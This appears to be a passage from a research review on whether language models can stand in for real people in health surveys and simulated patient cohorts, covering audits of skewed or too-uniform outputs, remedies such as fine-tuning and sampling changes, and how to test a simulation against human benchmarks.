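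Whether this is a fault depends on the use. A program that stores a single response as a patient's score records a nearly random result for many profiles. In a simulated population, though, people who share a profile should differ. Based on the published NHANES shares, two randomly chosen US adults would fall into different categories about 38% of the time. The rate of change is therefore not by itself a sign of a bad population, even though the models move between the wrong categories.

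Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model pick the most likely token each time, made the answers look steadier. In a follow-up with 12 profiles, the rate at which answers changed fell from 37% to 2% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 41% to 38% for GLM. At the ordinary setting, at least a fifth of responses fell on each side of the treatment threshold in 15 of the 48 model-profile combinations. At temperature 0, responses for these borderline profiles mostly fell on one side, which hid the uncertainty.

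### Plausible patients in the wrong population

Individually, most of the simulated patients pass a basic check. The American psychiatric manual DSM-5 requires at least one of two core symptoms, low mood or loss of interest, for a diagnosis of major depression. Keough found that 97.3% of the simulated patients who scored 10 or more reported at least one of these on more than half the days.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 90% of cases still passed when Keough kept each total but redrew the individual answers at random from the model's usual ones. Three of the models clearly beat their own chance level, but GLM did not. No clinician reviewed the cases, so the only evidence that they look right comes from one arithmetical rule.

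*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) is a clearer example of sound individual cases that form an unrepresentative population. Its physician-validated patient records are built from questions like those in medical board exams, so its mix of diseases follows those questions. Only 9.3% of its diagnoses are in the category that covers check-ups and other routine contact with health services, compared with 56.8% in Synthea, a record generator calibrated to population statistics. The project discloses this difference and doesn't present its patients as a representative population.

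Simulated patients can also be individually plausible but too alike. *The Average Patient* compared them with real people who had the same total questionnaire score, which separates how ill someone is from which symptoms they have. Across 17 models and several questionnaires, symptoms varied 1.5 to 11 times less among simulated patients with equal totals than among real respondents. At PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, at least 99% of the models' responses reported all of the first eight symptoms, versus 47% to 62% of comparable real people.

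People who fake an illness make this mistake less than models do. *The Average Patient* used data from a study in which uninjured students pretended to have been injured to get a tuition discount. On a trauma questionnaire, these students answered "not at all" 0.9 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. Models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often. Only 39 students were faking, so the 0.9 figure is imprecise, but the difference is large.

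Simulated patients generated from a stated severity are so alike that they are of limited use for testing interviewing programs. A program that reported every symptom as present would be right about nearly all of their symptoms, compared with 81% for patients built from real people's symptoms.

Models can describe severe depression when a prompt names it, but they don't produce it at anything like the real rate when given only demographics. Keough's cisgender patients never reached the severe range, while the models in *The Average Patient* had a median score of 25 when told they were severely depressed. Even the models told they had mild depression had a median of 12, which is in the moderate band.

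### Why subtracting the error would not repair the cohort

If every group scores too high by a known amount, subtracting that amount would correct the averages but little else. No cisgender patient in the audit scored 20 or more, so subtracting four points would leave none of them above 15 and move the cohort even further from containing a severe case. Many patients who had scored below four would end up with negative totals.

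Subtraction also leaves the relationships between symptoms as they were. A correlation measures whether two scores rise and fall together around their own averages, and moving the averages does not affect it:

correlation(X − a, Y − b) = correlation(X, Y)

Keough found that these relationships changed with the profile. For low-income profiles, fatigue and feelings of worthlessness tended to move in opposite directions (r = −0.23), while for high-income profiles they were almost unrelated (−0.03). This was the largest difference among the 28 possible pairs, so it is probably exaggerated. To measure the distance between two groups' full sets of correlations, Keough squared the difference for each pair, added the squares and took the square root. The distances were 0.37 to 0.80 between income groups, 0.41 to 0.54 between transgender and cisgender groups, and 0.17 to 0.21 between racial groups.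 Chance alone could produce distances of up to 0.19.

These distances compare simulated groups with one another, and real groups may differ too. A second test used the real data and measured the typical size of the correlations between symptoms that a single underlying severity could not explain. This was 0.04 for NHANES and 0.09 to 0.13 for the simulated groups. Part of the difference may come from the design, since symptoms are more strongly linked among people who vary widely in severity, and the simulated people vary less. The difference also depends on the model. Under one method, Gemini and GLM met the usual standard of fit in nine of 12 groups, while DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini met it in none.

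*The Average Patient* controls for severity by looking only at correlations between symptoms among people with the same total score. It then measures how closely the pattern of these correlations matches the one in NHANES, where 1 is a perfect match. Samples of real people scored 0.53 to 0.77, while the models scored 0.13 to 0.61, with all but one of the 17 below the real samples. This is the stronger evidence that the models get the relationships between symptoms wrong.

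Correcting one characteristic at a time has a further weakness, because it is enough only if errors add up, so that the error for a low-income Black woman is the sum of separate errors for income, race and gender. In Keough's data, such corrections would miss some combinations by about 0.4 points in either direction. That hardly matters for one patient, but it is larger than the real gap between Black and White adults. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which also used NHANES, found that human answers could calibrate a model's population estimates. Predicting individuals remained difficult because the model could not distinguish between people with the same demographic profile.

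### How much weight the depression audit can bear

The size of the inflation is the least certain of Keough's main results. NHANES interviewers ask the questions in person, which may lead people to admit to fewer symptoms, while the models answer in writing. The prompt also described a clinical screening, and people who attend a clinic are more depressed than the general public. Keough estimated from published figures that primary-care patients average between 4.6 and 5.6 points. Compared with those figures, the simulated average of 6.99 is only 1.4 to 2.4 points too high, instead of 4.0. An American internet panel with no clinical setting averaged 6.4, which is closer still, though people who volunteer for such panels tend to report more depression.

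Comparing the low-income profile with low-income adults on Medicaid also reduces the largest group error, from 5.5 to 4.2 points. This comparison is fairer because the profile mentioned Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, which many join because of a disability. But the prompt asked for answers typical of the US population, so the general public isn't an unfair benchmark. None of these adjustments would explain why severe cases are missing.

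The audit can't show whether the models produce as much variety as a real population, because it used one fixed description of a person for each combination of characteristics. Real low-income White married men differ in health, work and family history, which the prompts left out. *The Average Patient* notes that Keough withdrew a result on reduced variance from an earlier version. Comparisons using detailed profiles of real people, such as Powdthavee's on life satisfaction, provide better evidence about variety.

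Keough worked alone and without funding, and no other team seems to have repeated the audit. But the data and code are public, and a rerun of 12 profiles eight months later gave averages within about 0.2 points of the originals. Keough chose cheap models because large simulations tend to use them, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to the strongest current models. There is still some reason to expect the general problem to persist, because *The Average Patient* found that larger models in the same family did not reliably give more varied answers, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found too little variation across a lineup covering every major model family up to mid-2026.

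Keough suspects that the models have learned a few typical profiles of a depressed person and select among them. Testing this properly would require a base model, Keough says, and the audit did not include one. If the models tend to avoid the ends of any answer scale, that would explain some of the same results.

### Whole health surveys for two American states

In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) had models generate health-survey data for Colorado and Mississippi, two states that differ widely in income and health. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 6,220 simulated people for Colorado and 3,044 for Mississippi, each with answers to 14 questions from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a large federal health survey. The researchers gave the models no target figures.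 They requested people representative of the state's adults in 2023, in batches of 75 so that a model could keep track of the mix within each batch.

The team measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their midpoint. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The table shows the average over both states and both models.

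| Question | Divergence from the real survey |
|---|---|
| Sex | 0.000 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.005 |
| Exercise | 0.009 |
| Age | 0.010 |
| General health | 0.016 |
| Depression | 0.020 |
| Smoking | 0.043 |
| Income | 0.045 |
| Heart disease | 0.049 |
| Diabetes | 0.054 |
| Health insurance | 0.129 |

Small divergences can represent large errors. If 10% of real people have a disease, a simulation that gives it to 30% has a divergence of about 0.05, and so does one that gives it to nobody. The results for heart disease and diabetes are therefore poor. The results for sex and exercise are good, although the split between men and women is easy to match because it is about even.

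The models' worst failure was on insurance coverage. Gemini put too many people on employers' plans, GPT put too many on Medicaid, and both produced too few uninsured people, with none in GPT's data. A study of access to health care that used GPT's data would therefore miss the uninsured, the group that most needs studying.

Both models generated Coloradans who were healthier, richer and better educated than their Mississippians, as in reality, although the models slightly exaggerated how healthy Coloradans are. Anderson and colleagues see this as evidence that the models were not simply generating average Americans. They warn, however, that BRFSS is a well-known public survey, so some of its results were probably in the models' training data.

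The team then used iterative proportional fitting, a standard method, to turn the records into a full population of each state. The method gives each record a weight and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the totals for age, race, sex, income and education match the census in every neighbourhood. Like the correction Argyle and colleagues applied to their simulated voters, the weighting changes the number of people from each background but not how they answer.

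The reweighting reduced some errors and increased others. In GPT's Mississippi data, the error in insurance fell from 0.178 to 0.121, while the error in body mass index rose from 0.008 to 0.048. Reweighting could not restore the uninsured people missing from GPT's data, because it cannot fill a category that has no records.

Neighbourhood maps of poor general health matched federal estimates surprisingly well, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.87, close to the 0.83 achieved with real survey records. Much of that success may come from the census totals. A model only has to link poor health with factors such as low income and age, because the census data already show where people with those characteristics live. For insurance, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.26, compared with 0.48 to 0.59 for real records.

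Adding more questions would probably make the task harder. In *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation* (2025), commercial models produced realistic records with a few variables, but quality fell significantly when the records had to include all 83.

### Tests outside the United States

The best recent test outside the US is *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026), which compared three models with a 2022 European Union survey in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Three questions give a loneliness score from 3 to 9. In all four countries, adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier than those aged 65 or over, although many people associate loneliness with old age. The table shows the older group's average minus the younger group's, so the survey gaps are negative.

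| Country | Survey | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | +0.93 | −0.23 | −0.93 |
| Italy | −0.89 | +1.23 | +0.65 | −0.86 |
| Poland | −1.10 | +1.37 | +0.39 | −0.63 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | +0.03 | −0.47 | −0.74 |

Mistral and GPT overestimated older people's loneliness in every country, by 0.6 to 2.0 points. This fits the stereotype that older people are lonely, though Li and colleagues point out that their study design can't establish the cause. Including the person's age made Mistral's estimates worse.

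DeepSeek's loneliness scores for France were about 0.7 points too low for both groups, but the gap between the groups was almost exactly right because the two errors cancelled out. Judging a simulation by the gap alone can therefore hide errors in the overall level. A health ministry using these results would correctly identify the lonelier group but misjudge how much loneliness there is.

Li and colleagues also asked the models to estimate each group's distribution of scores directly. GPT's estimates were within about 0.1 points of the real averages in France and Italy, even though it had reversed the Italian gap when answering as individuals. As with Jang and colleagues' numbers and letters, the model could describe a distribution that its own answers did not follow. All prompts were in English, and the results might have been different in each country's language.

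There is less evidence on illness itself. *The Average Patient* used questionnaire data from Mexico, rural China, Britain and Greece, and the simulated patients were again too uniform. For example, 18% of the Mexican respondents reported every problem on an eating-disorder questionnaire, compared with 71% to 100% of simulated patients with similar totals, depending on the model. But the prompts did not ask for Mexican or Chinese patients, so the study can't show how well models simulate those populations. *Implicit bias in digital health* covers several countries but is about attitudes to health policy. When asked whether a government should put health spending ahead of tax cuts, the Chinese model Qwen 3 chose health spending every time.

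Apart from the audits of invented patients, no published test seems to compare the rates of diabetes, heart disease or other chronic illnesses in a model's output with those in a national health survey outside the United States.

### Groups and illnesses without a benchmark

The models in Keough's audit gave transgender people much higher depression scores than cisgender people, by 2.7 points for women and 3.4 for men. Only 16 of the 28,800 responses reached the severe range, and all 16 were for transgender profiles. Transgender people may in fact score higher, but the difference ranged from 0.8 points in GPT-4o mini to 6.2 in Gemini, so at least one model must be far from the real difference.

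No usable federal data show which. In 2022, the National Health Interview Survey gave the full PHQ-8 to 27,651 adults and included trial questions on gender identity. The agency that runs the survey made the gender answers available only through a secure research centre. It reports that the 2024 answers are unavailable even there, after a January 2025 executive order on gender, and it dropped the questions in 2025. BRFSS has combined the PHQ-8 with gender identity questions in only one state in one year. Smaller studies of transgender people exist, but they recruit mainly through clinics and support networks, where people in distress are likely to be over-represented.

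Researchers have compared models' output with disabled people's writing, but apparently not with population data on disability. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, had three models write social media posts as people with conditions such as autism, blindness or cerebral palsy, then compared these with Reddit posts by disabled people. The models' posts were far more cheerful and left out much of the difficulty that real people described. However, people who post about a disability on Reddit aren't a representative sample and may be more likely to write when they are struggling.

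Bombieri and colleagues also cite a study in which models filled in questionnaires as disabled people, and the answers showed less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. The study treats these answers as stereotypes. Disabled people do have lower incomes on average, so telling a stereotype from an accurate difference would require comparing the answers with survey data. BRFSS data allow this comparison because the survey includes questions about serious difficulty with seeing, hearing or walking.

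Work on people who live with a long-term illness is similarly indirect. Anderson and colleagues measured how many simulated people had diabetes or heart disease, which doesn't show whether those people's other answers resemble those of real patients. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) had a model respond to hospital discharge summaries as different kinds of patient. Its responses matched those of real people 85% of the time for people with more education and 73% for those with less. If this gap holds more widely, testing hospital leaflets on simulated patients would be least reliable for the readers most likely to misunderstand them.

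No study seems to have compared simulated patients with rare diseases to a real population. The nearest work, *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling* (2026), uses models in place of medical experts and draws its patient data from a registry. General surveys include too few people with rare diseases for such a comparison. A disease that affects one person in 2,000, the European Union's upper limit for a rare disease, would affect about 21 of the 41,714 adults in the NHANES depression data, which is not enough to show how patients differ by race, sex or age. For most rare diseases, a benchmark would have to come from patient registries, which include only diagnosed patients who agreed to take part.

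## Trials of ways to restore missing variation

A useful remedy has to restore a model's missing answers in roughly the right proportions. Adding variety is easy but not enough, since a program that picks survey answers at random gives varied answers that match no real group of people. Researchers have tried changing the prompt, the method of sampling from the model, the data used for further training, and the objective of that training.

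### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed that raters prefer typical text, also proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the user prompts the model for several answers in one reply, each with an estimated probability. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) uses a version of the prompt that also tells the model to "randomly sample the responses from the full distribution". The method relies on models being better at describing a distribution than at following it across separate calls.

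Jang and colleagues tested ten ways of asking GPT-4o to match simple target distributions. Eight asked for one answer per call, with additions such as feedback on earlier answers, worked examples or a sampling algorithm. With each of these eight, the average total variation distance from the target was at least 0.43. Asking for a list of answers or a table of probabilities reduced it to 0.03.

Real opinions are harder to reproduce, because the prompt doesn't contain the right answer. On 100 questions from Pew surveys, asking the model once for the whole distribution of answers came within 0.22 of the real answers, compared with 0.46 for 100 separate personas. The single request was also closer on the 25 questions that the model described worst, at 0.34 compared with 0.49.

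*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses the accuracy of such estimates as the number of real respondents needed to match it. The best model was as accurate as a sample of 28 people on questions that pollsters had asked only once, and 75 on recurring ones. A random sample of 28 people has a standard error of about nine percentage points on an evenly divided question. Guessing an even split was as accurate as a sample of 4.4 people, and the raw next-token probabilities of three small open models were less accurate than that.

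Verbalized sampling may add little to a plain request for a list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked to list up to 100 answers, and 87% with a verbalized-sampling prompt. With a small Llama model, verbalized sampling covered about one percentage point more than the plain request. Both methods also produce a list or a table, which isn't enough for a study that needs a full set of linked answers from each person.

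### Telling the model the right proportions

Putting the epidemiology in the prompt may not correct the skew in invented patients. Xing and Gouliev's instruction to follow the real distribution did not work, and Jang and colleagues' results suggest that exact figures might not help either if each call produces one patient. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. It never chose the middle numbers, but it answered 1 every time. When they swapped the percentages in a 70/30 target, the model switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. Adding a sampling algorithm to the prompt doesn't solve this, because the algorithm needs a random number and the model doesn't choose numbers randomly.

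Ordinary software can supply the randomness instead. A researcher could draw each patient's race, sex and age from an epidemiological table, then ask the model to write a vignette about that person. Argyle and colleagues made the same correction when they took their voters' backgrounds from a real survey. This method guarantees the right case mix for the characteristics in the table, as long as the table gives their combinations and not just separate totals. It doesn't reduce sameness in the rest of the vignette, such as the patient's job, symptoms or family.

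### Richer profiles and varied claims

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* used food diaries from NHANES to test whether more detail about each person would restore the differences between people. Given only demographic and lifestyle facts, models missed the real average of 1,766 kilocalories a day by 88%. Adding a description of each person's habits, which another model wrote from their earlier answers, reduced the error only to 82%. The same method reduced the error on a political question from 31% to 20% and slightly increased it on an economic one.

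The format of a profile can matter as well as its content. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three recent models predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans from six facts about each person. They moved party identification to different places in the profile and compared a casual prompt with a formal survey record. Agreement with individuals' real answers improved in 23 of the 24 comparisons, though only seven of the gains remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But on confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, the formal prompts made Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall distribution of answers less accurate.

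Their results with the original prompt also show why the amount of variation is a poor target by itself. When the models predicted people's answers on whether vaccines are safe, the variance of GPT-5.4-mini's predictions was 0.26 times the real variance, while Claude's was 1.64 times. Claude's extra variation was mostly wrong. It predicted that 34% of people would disagree that vaccines are safe, compared with 4% in the survey, and its average error was 2.7 times as large for Republicans as for Democrats. About a quarter of real respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, an answer the three models almost never gave.

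Yu and colleagues tried to draw out more viewpoints before the model answered. For each characteristic of a person, such as sex or education, their method generates five claims about the question and summarises where they conflict. The model is then given all the summaries and answers the question. The answers became more varied, but they were closer to the real distribution than answers to a direct question in only five of nine combinations of model and topic. In one case, the model had to answer as a man who agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. It produced one claim supporting that view and one opposing it, then disagreed with the view.

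### Changing the sampling

Raising the temperature flattens a model's output distribution without changing the order of the answers. Suppose a model gives a sarcoidosis patient a 97% chance of being Black and a 3% chance of being White, while the real split between these two groups is about 37 to 63. At a temperature of 2, the model's split becomes 85 to 15. Higher temperatures bring it closer to 50/50, but no temperature can make White patients the majority.

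Temperature also affects every token, including those that already had the right probabilities. If a higher setting gives each token a 1% chance of being nonsense, only about 8% of 250-token vignettes will contain no nonsense. Slocum and colleagues found that at a temperature of 1.4, a model's short stories about doctors became more varied but filled with non-words.

Some sampling methods prevent nonsense by discarding unlikely tokens. One of them, min-p, can be set to drop any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. If a model strongly favors one group, this cutoff could remove a minority group from its output altogether.

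Jang and colleagues got more useful variation by randomly changing the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona between calls. Across the 100 Pew questions, this reduced the distance between the simulated and real answers from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. Changing only spaces and punctuation had no effect, and on a subset of the questions, a temperature of 1.5 produced about an eighth as much improvement. The gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variation wasn't just noise.

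A distance of 0.36 is still large. Rewording prompts may restore less variation among invented patients, since Zack and colleagues used ten differently worded prompts and still got almost only Black sarcoidosis patients.

### Fine-tuning on people's answers

The most successful remedy trains the model further on answers from the people it should imitate. Skobelev and colleagues measured the effect with a collision ratio, which compares how often two answers from the model match with how often two people's answers do. The probability of a match, or collision, is

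C = sum over all answers of p²

where p is the probability of each answer. If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, two randomly chosen people agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. A model that says yes 95% of the time agrees with itself with probability 0.905. Its collision ratio is 0.905/0.58, or about 1.6. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means too much. At a ratio of 2, the model has half as many effective choices as people do.

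Supervised fine-tuning can leave a model on either side of 1. Skobelev and colleagues imagine repeating the training many times with fresh data, and show that the average ratio is

1 + (variance + squared bias + 2 × alignment) / C(people)

Variance is how much the model's probabilities change from one training run to the next, summed over the answers. Bias is the model's average probability for an answer minus the share of people who give it. Alignment is the sum of each answer's bias multiplied by that share. It is positive when the model overestimates common answers and negative when it overestimates rare ones.

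Too little data can produce too little variety even without any bias. For example, each training run might teach a model to copy the answers of three random people from the 70/30 population. On average over many runs, the model says yes 70% of the time, but each run repeats a small and often one-sided sample. The expected collision probability (the chance that two answers from the same run match) is 0.58 + 0.42/3, or 0.72, which is 1.24 times the population's 0.58.

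A model that starts with an even split shows the opposite error before it has learned anything. Its bias is −0.2 for yes and +0.2 for no, so the squared bias is 0.08 and twice the alignment is −0.16. These sum to −0.08, which lowers the collision probability to 0.50 and the ratio to 0.86.

With enough data, both errors should shrink. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people's distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. Supervised training works by reducing this divergence.

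They tested the prediction on four small instruction-tuned models, using the General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey (WVS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES). Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question, and the team recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer option. The table shows the median ratio across thousands of question-group pairs, before and after training on the largest set of answers.

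| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 |

Three of the four models started at 1.6 to 2.9 times the human collision rate, and all of them ended close to 1. About 3,000 example answers were enough to bring every median within 10% of the human level. Smaller training sets sometimes moved a model further from the human rate. On the GSS, the smaller Qwen model rose from 0.99 to 2.22 times the human rate before it recovered.

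In a separate programming test, the two Qwen models' programs initially varied more than those written by humans, and the two Gemma models' programs varied less. Training on human-written programs brought both pairs closer to the human level. Training can therefore increase the low variety of tuned models, at least for models of this size and tasks with suitable data.

### What a correct spread leaves open

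A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the answers are right, since a model that reverses a 70/30 split also has a ratio of 1. Before fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen model had a ratio near 1 on all three surveys, but its median distance from people's answers was at least 0.32. Fine-tuning also improved accuracy, reducing the median distance to between 0.06 and 0.11 for every model and survey.

Those figures include people whose answers the models had trained on. The distance fell to between 0.19 and 0.28 for respondents the team had kept out of training. Much of the remaining distance may be noise, because some groups in this check had only five people. On a question with a 70/30 split, even a perfect model would appear to be about 0.17 away from the answers of five random people.

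The median can also be near 1 when some groups' answers are far too uniform and others' are far too varied. The main results covered only groups with at least 60 respondents to a question, which leaves out the small groups that a model is most likely to get wrong. A fine-tuned model can perform unevenly even for large groups. In the NHANES trial, the model's estimate of average energy intake was off by 4.6% for women and 13.9% for men.

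The larger limitation is that the method needs data from the population in question. In the same trial, fine-tuning on earlier answers to the NHANES diary reduced the error in average energy intake from 88% to 7%, while fine-tuning on a large collection of opinion surveys raised it to 181%. Even the 7% error was only slightly better than the 7.6% from reusing people's diaries from the previous day.

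*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning is most useful when real data are limited but not extremely scarce, so an organisation with plenty of survey data may have little need for simulated answers. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, found that predictions from conventional statistical models added more precision to American health and opinion surveys than predictions from language models did.

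Fine-tuning on one question at a time can also produce simulated people whose answers are inconsistent with each other. A model may generate the right shares of satisfied and happy people without making satisfied people more likely to be happy. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, measured this with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is close to 1 when people answer related questions consistently. In European survey data from countries left out of training, a model fine-tuned on single questions matched the answer shares well, but its alpha differed from the real one by an average of 0.49.

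Their solution uses two fine-tuned models. One estimates the share of people who give each answer, and the other generates completed questionnaires, with each answer depending on the previous ones. Software then reweights the questionnaires until their totals match the estimated shares. This reduced the error in alpha to 0.03 without reducing accuracy on single questions. In a test on new questions, with only 1,000 people's questionnaires for training, the error was 0.07 instead of 0.41. As in the simulated Mississippi survey, reweighting can't add a kind of person the model never generates.

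These health trials cover diet, vaccine attitudes and general health surveys. In a comparable trial for invented patients, researchers would fine-tune a model on real case records, then check the case mix and the variety of symptoms within each group, for diseases that appear in the training data and diseases that don't.

### Undoing or changing the tuning

Developers who have no data on the target population can try to recover the variety that a model had before tuning. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaces some of a tuned model's layers with the corresponding layers of its base model. This widened the range of correct answers to open-ended questions in three model families, and it also worked when combined with verbalized sampling. But the method can only restore what the base model had, including any skew from the training text.

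Slocum and colleagues instead change the objective of preference training, by separating the two bonuses in the KL penalty. The entropy bonus gets its own weight, written here as γ, and the bonus for answers that the starting model found likely keeps the weight β:

expected reward + γ × entropy − β × (average of −ln π₀(y))

As before, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for answer y, and the average is over the tuned model's answers. When γ equals β, this is the ordinary objective. If a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the ideal result is

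odds of A after training = (odds before)^(β/γ) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/γ)

In the earlier example, the model started at 70% A and 30% B, and 55% of raters preferred A. Ordinary training with β = 0.1 reduced B to 5%. Setting γ to 0.2 leaves B at 19%, and setting it to 1 leaves B at 43%, close to the 45% of raters who preferred it.

In tests on a small Mistral model, the new objective gave a better balance of quality and variety than raising the temperature did. On 60 political statements, it widened the range of positions about as much as a temperature of 1.4 did, but kept the text more coherent. Quality still fell at high settings, so Slocum and colleagues recommend a compromise between ordinary training and full proportionality. They didn't compare the political answers with those of any real population.

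Raising γ with β fixed flattens the probabilities of whole answers but keeps their order, so in simulation the method, like temperature, can't correct a model that ranks the wrong group first. It also still targets the raters' split rather than the population's.

Dierking and colleagues let the developer set the target directly. Their method, stance-distribution matching, starts with a chosen mix of views on a topic, such as half individualist and half collectivist. During training, one AI judge identifies the prompts that raise the topic, and another rates where each answer falls between the two views. The training then penalises the model when the mix of ratings departs from the target. In theory, the ideal result changes how often each view appears but not how the model expresses it:

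share of a view ∝ (share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w

Here w runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the strength of the penalty. If ordinary training gives a 95/5 split and the target is 50/50, the result is 81/19 when w is 0.5 and 57/43 when w is 0.9.

The evidence so far is a preliminary test of one small Llama model in two settings. In both settings, training pushed the model towards one side of a rewarded value and moved its answers on another value closer to the target mix. Dierking and colleagues do not settle whether the method preserves steerability.

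To save computation, the practical version matches the mix across all the prompts on a topic, not for each prompt. A model could therefore meet the target by always giving one view about work and the opposite view about family. In simulated patients, the same shortcut could give the right racial mix overall while making every sarcoidosis patient Black and every multiple sclerosis patient White. A simulator would need a separate target for each disease.

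### Who chooses the mix

These training methods differ in who sets the proportions. Raters set them under Slocum and colleagues' objective, the developer sets them in stance-distribution matching, and survey participants set them when a model is fine-tuned on a survey. A simulator's proportions should depend on its purpose. A single target built into a model could not serve both a hospital planning its services, which needs the local case mix, and a medical school, which might include more patients from small groups so that students see some of them.

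An assistant is a different case because each person usually sees one answer, not the distribution of answers. If a model chose which opinion to give at random, in proportion to the responses in a national survey, someone who asked the same question twice might get opposite advice. Dierking and colleagues argue that the mix across many conversations is what matters, but each person would still receive a view chosen partly by chance.

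An assistant can answer a contested question by describing the range of views in one reply, which current models do better than sampling from that range. It also needs to be steerable, but neither ability requires its default answers to match a population's. For simulating a population, a separate model fine-tuned on suitable human data is therefore the better choice where such data exist. Where they don't, a researcher can at least choose the proportion of each group instead of leaving it to the model, though the variety within each group will still depend on what the model has learned.

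## How to test a model before it stands in for people

Better prompts, fine-tuning and reweighting can improve a simulation, but only a comparison with real people can show whether it is good enough for a particular use. Researchers should plan that comparison before they see any results, because there are many ways to score a simulation, and someone who chooses one afterwards can usually find one that makes the model look good.

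### What has to match

The plan starts with the target population and the quantity the project needs. A model that simulates American adults well may do badly on American adults with diabetes, so the plan has to describe the population specifically. The quantity could be a mean, a share, a gap between groups, a spread or the effect of a treatment, and different errors matter for each. Suppose a health department simulates people's willingness to have a new vaccine, and the model's figure is always ten percentage points too high. The department would overestimate how many doses to order, but it could still choose correctly between two leaflets, because the error is the same for both. The department should also decide in advance how large an error it can accept.

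The next step is to choose a human benchmark. It should be recent, because opinions change, and it should have collected answers in a comparable way, since people may admit to fewer symptoms in an interview than on a form. It also needs enough people from each group of interest. In its 2026 reference survey, Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for the 1,017 women aged 65 or over, but 7.1 points for the 299 women aged 18 to 29. The larger margin is as wide as that of a simple random sample of about 190 people, probably because weighting makes some respondents count more than others. The survey's estimates for Asian adults represent only English speakers, so they can't be used to test how well a model simulates Asian adults who don't speak English.

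Researchers are also most tempted to simulate small groups, because recruiting real members is expensive. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) think simulated answers are probably less accurate for populations that cost more to reach.

### Three ways to obtain a distribution

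A survey gives the share of people who chose each option. To get comparable shares from a model, a researcher can read its token probabilities, run the prompt many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state percentages.

Token probabilities come from a single run, but they require access to the model's scores. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out that many providers return only the most likely tokens, which can leave an unpopular option with no probability. A model may also begin its reply with words such as "My answer is", in which case the probabilities for the first token reveal little about which option it will choose. Researchers can reduce these problems by restricting the model to the permitted options or by supplying the opening words themselves.

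Repeated sampling is closest to how most simulations work, but it needs many runs. One method in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) takes five samples per prompt. Five samples can produce only estimates that are multiples of 20%, and on an evenly split question the standard error is 22 percentage points.

A model can state in one reply what percentage of people would choose each answer, and these stated percentages often match surveys best. Hu and colleagues found that stated percentages matched surveys more closely than token probabilities did for every tuned model they tested. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which stated percentages also did better than a list of simulated answers that the model wrote in one reply.

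Sampling a model's answers repeatedly and asking it to state probabilities can give very different results. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was asked to name a travel destination in 300 separate calls and gave only two different answers. When it stated a probability for each destination in a single reply, it listed about 35. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions was at least 0.61, where 1 means no overlap. Single choices measure which answer the model would give, while stated probabilities measure how common it estimates each answer to be. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares such disagreements to a known inconsistency in which a model contradicts its own answer when judging it.

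A test should obtain the distribution the same way the project will. The fact that a model can state accurate percentages doesn't justify using it to generate 1,000 individual respondents.

### Fixing the model, prompt and settings

The results of a test apply only to the exact set-up used, so researchers should record the model's version, the full prompt, the temperature, the date and whether the model had access to earlier respondents' answers. That access can make later answers depend on earlier ones, whereas most statistical methods assume that answers are independent.

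Providers can change a commercial model without notice, as happened during Bisbee and colleagues' study. Rothschild and colleagues recommend periodically rerunning a fixed set of test cases to detect such changes. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping their own copy of an open-weight model.

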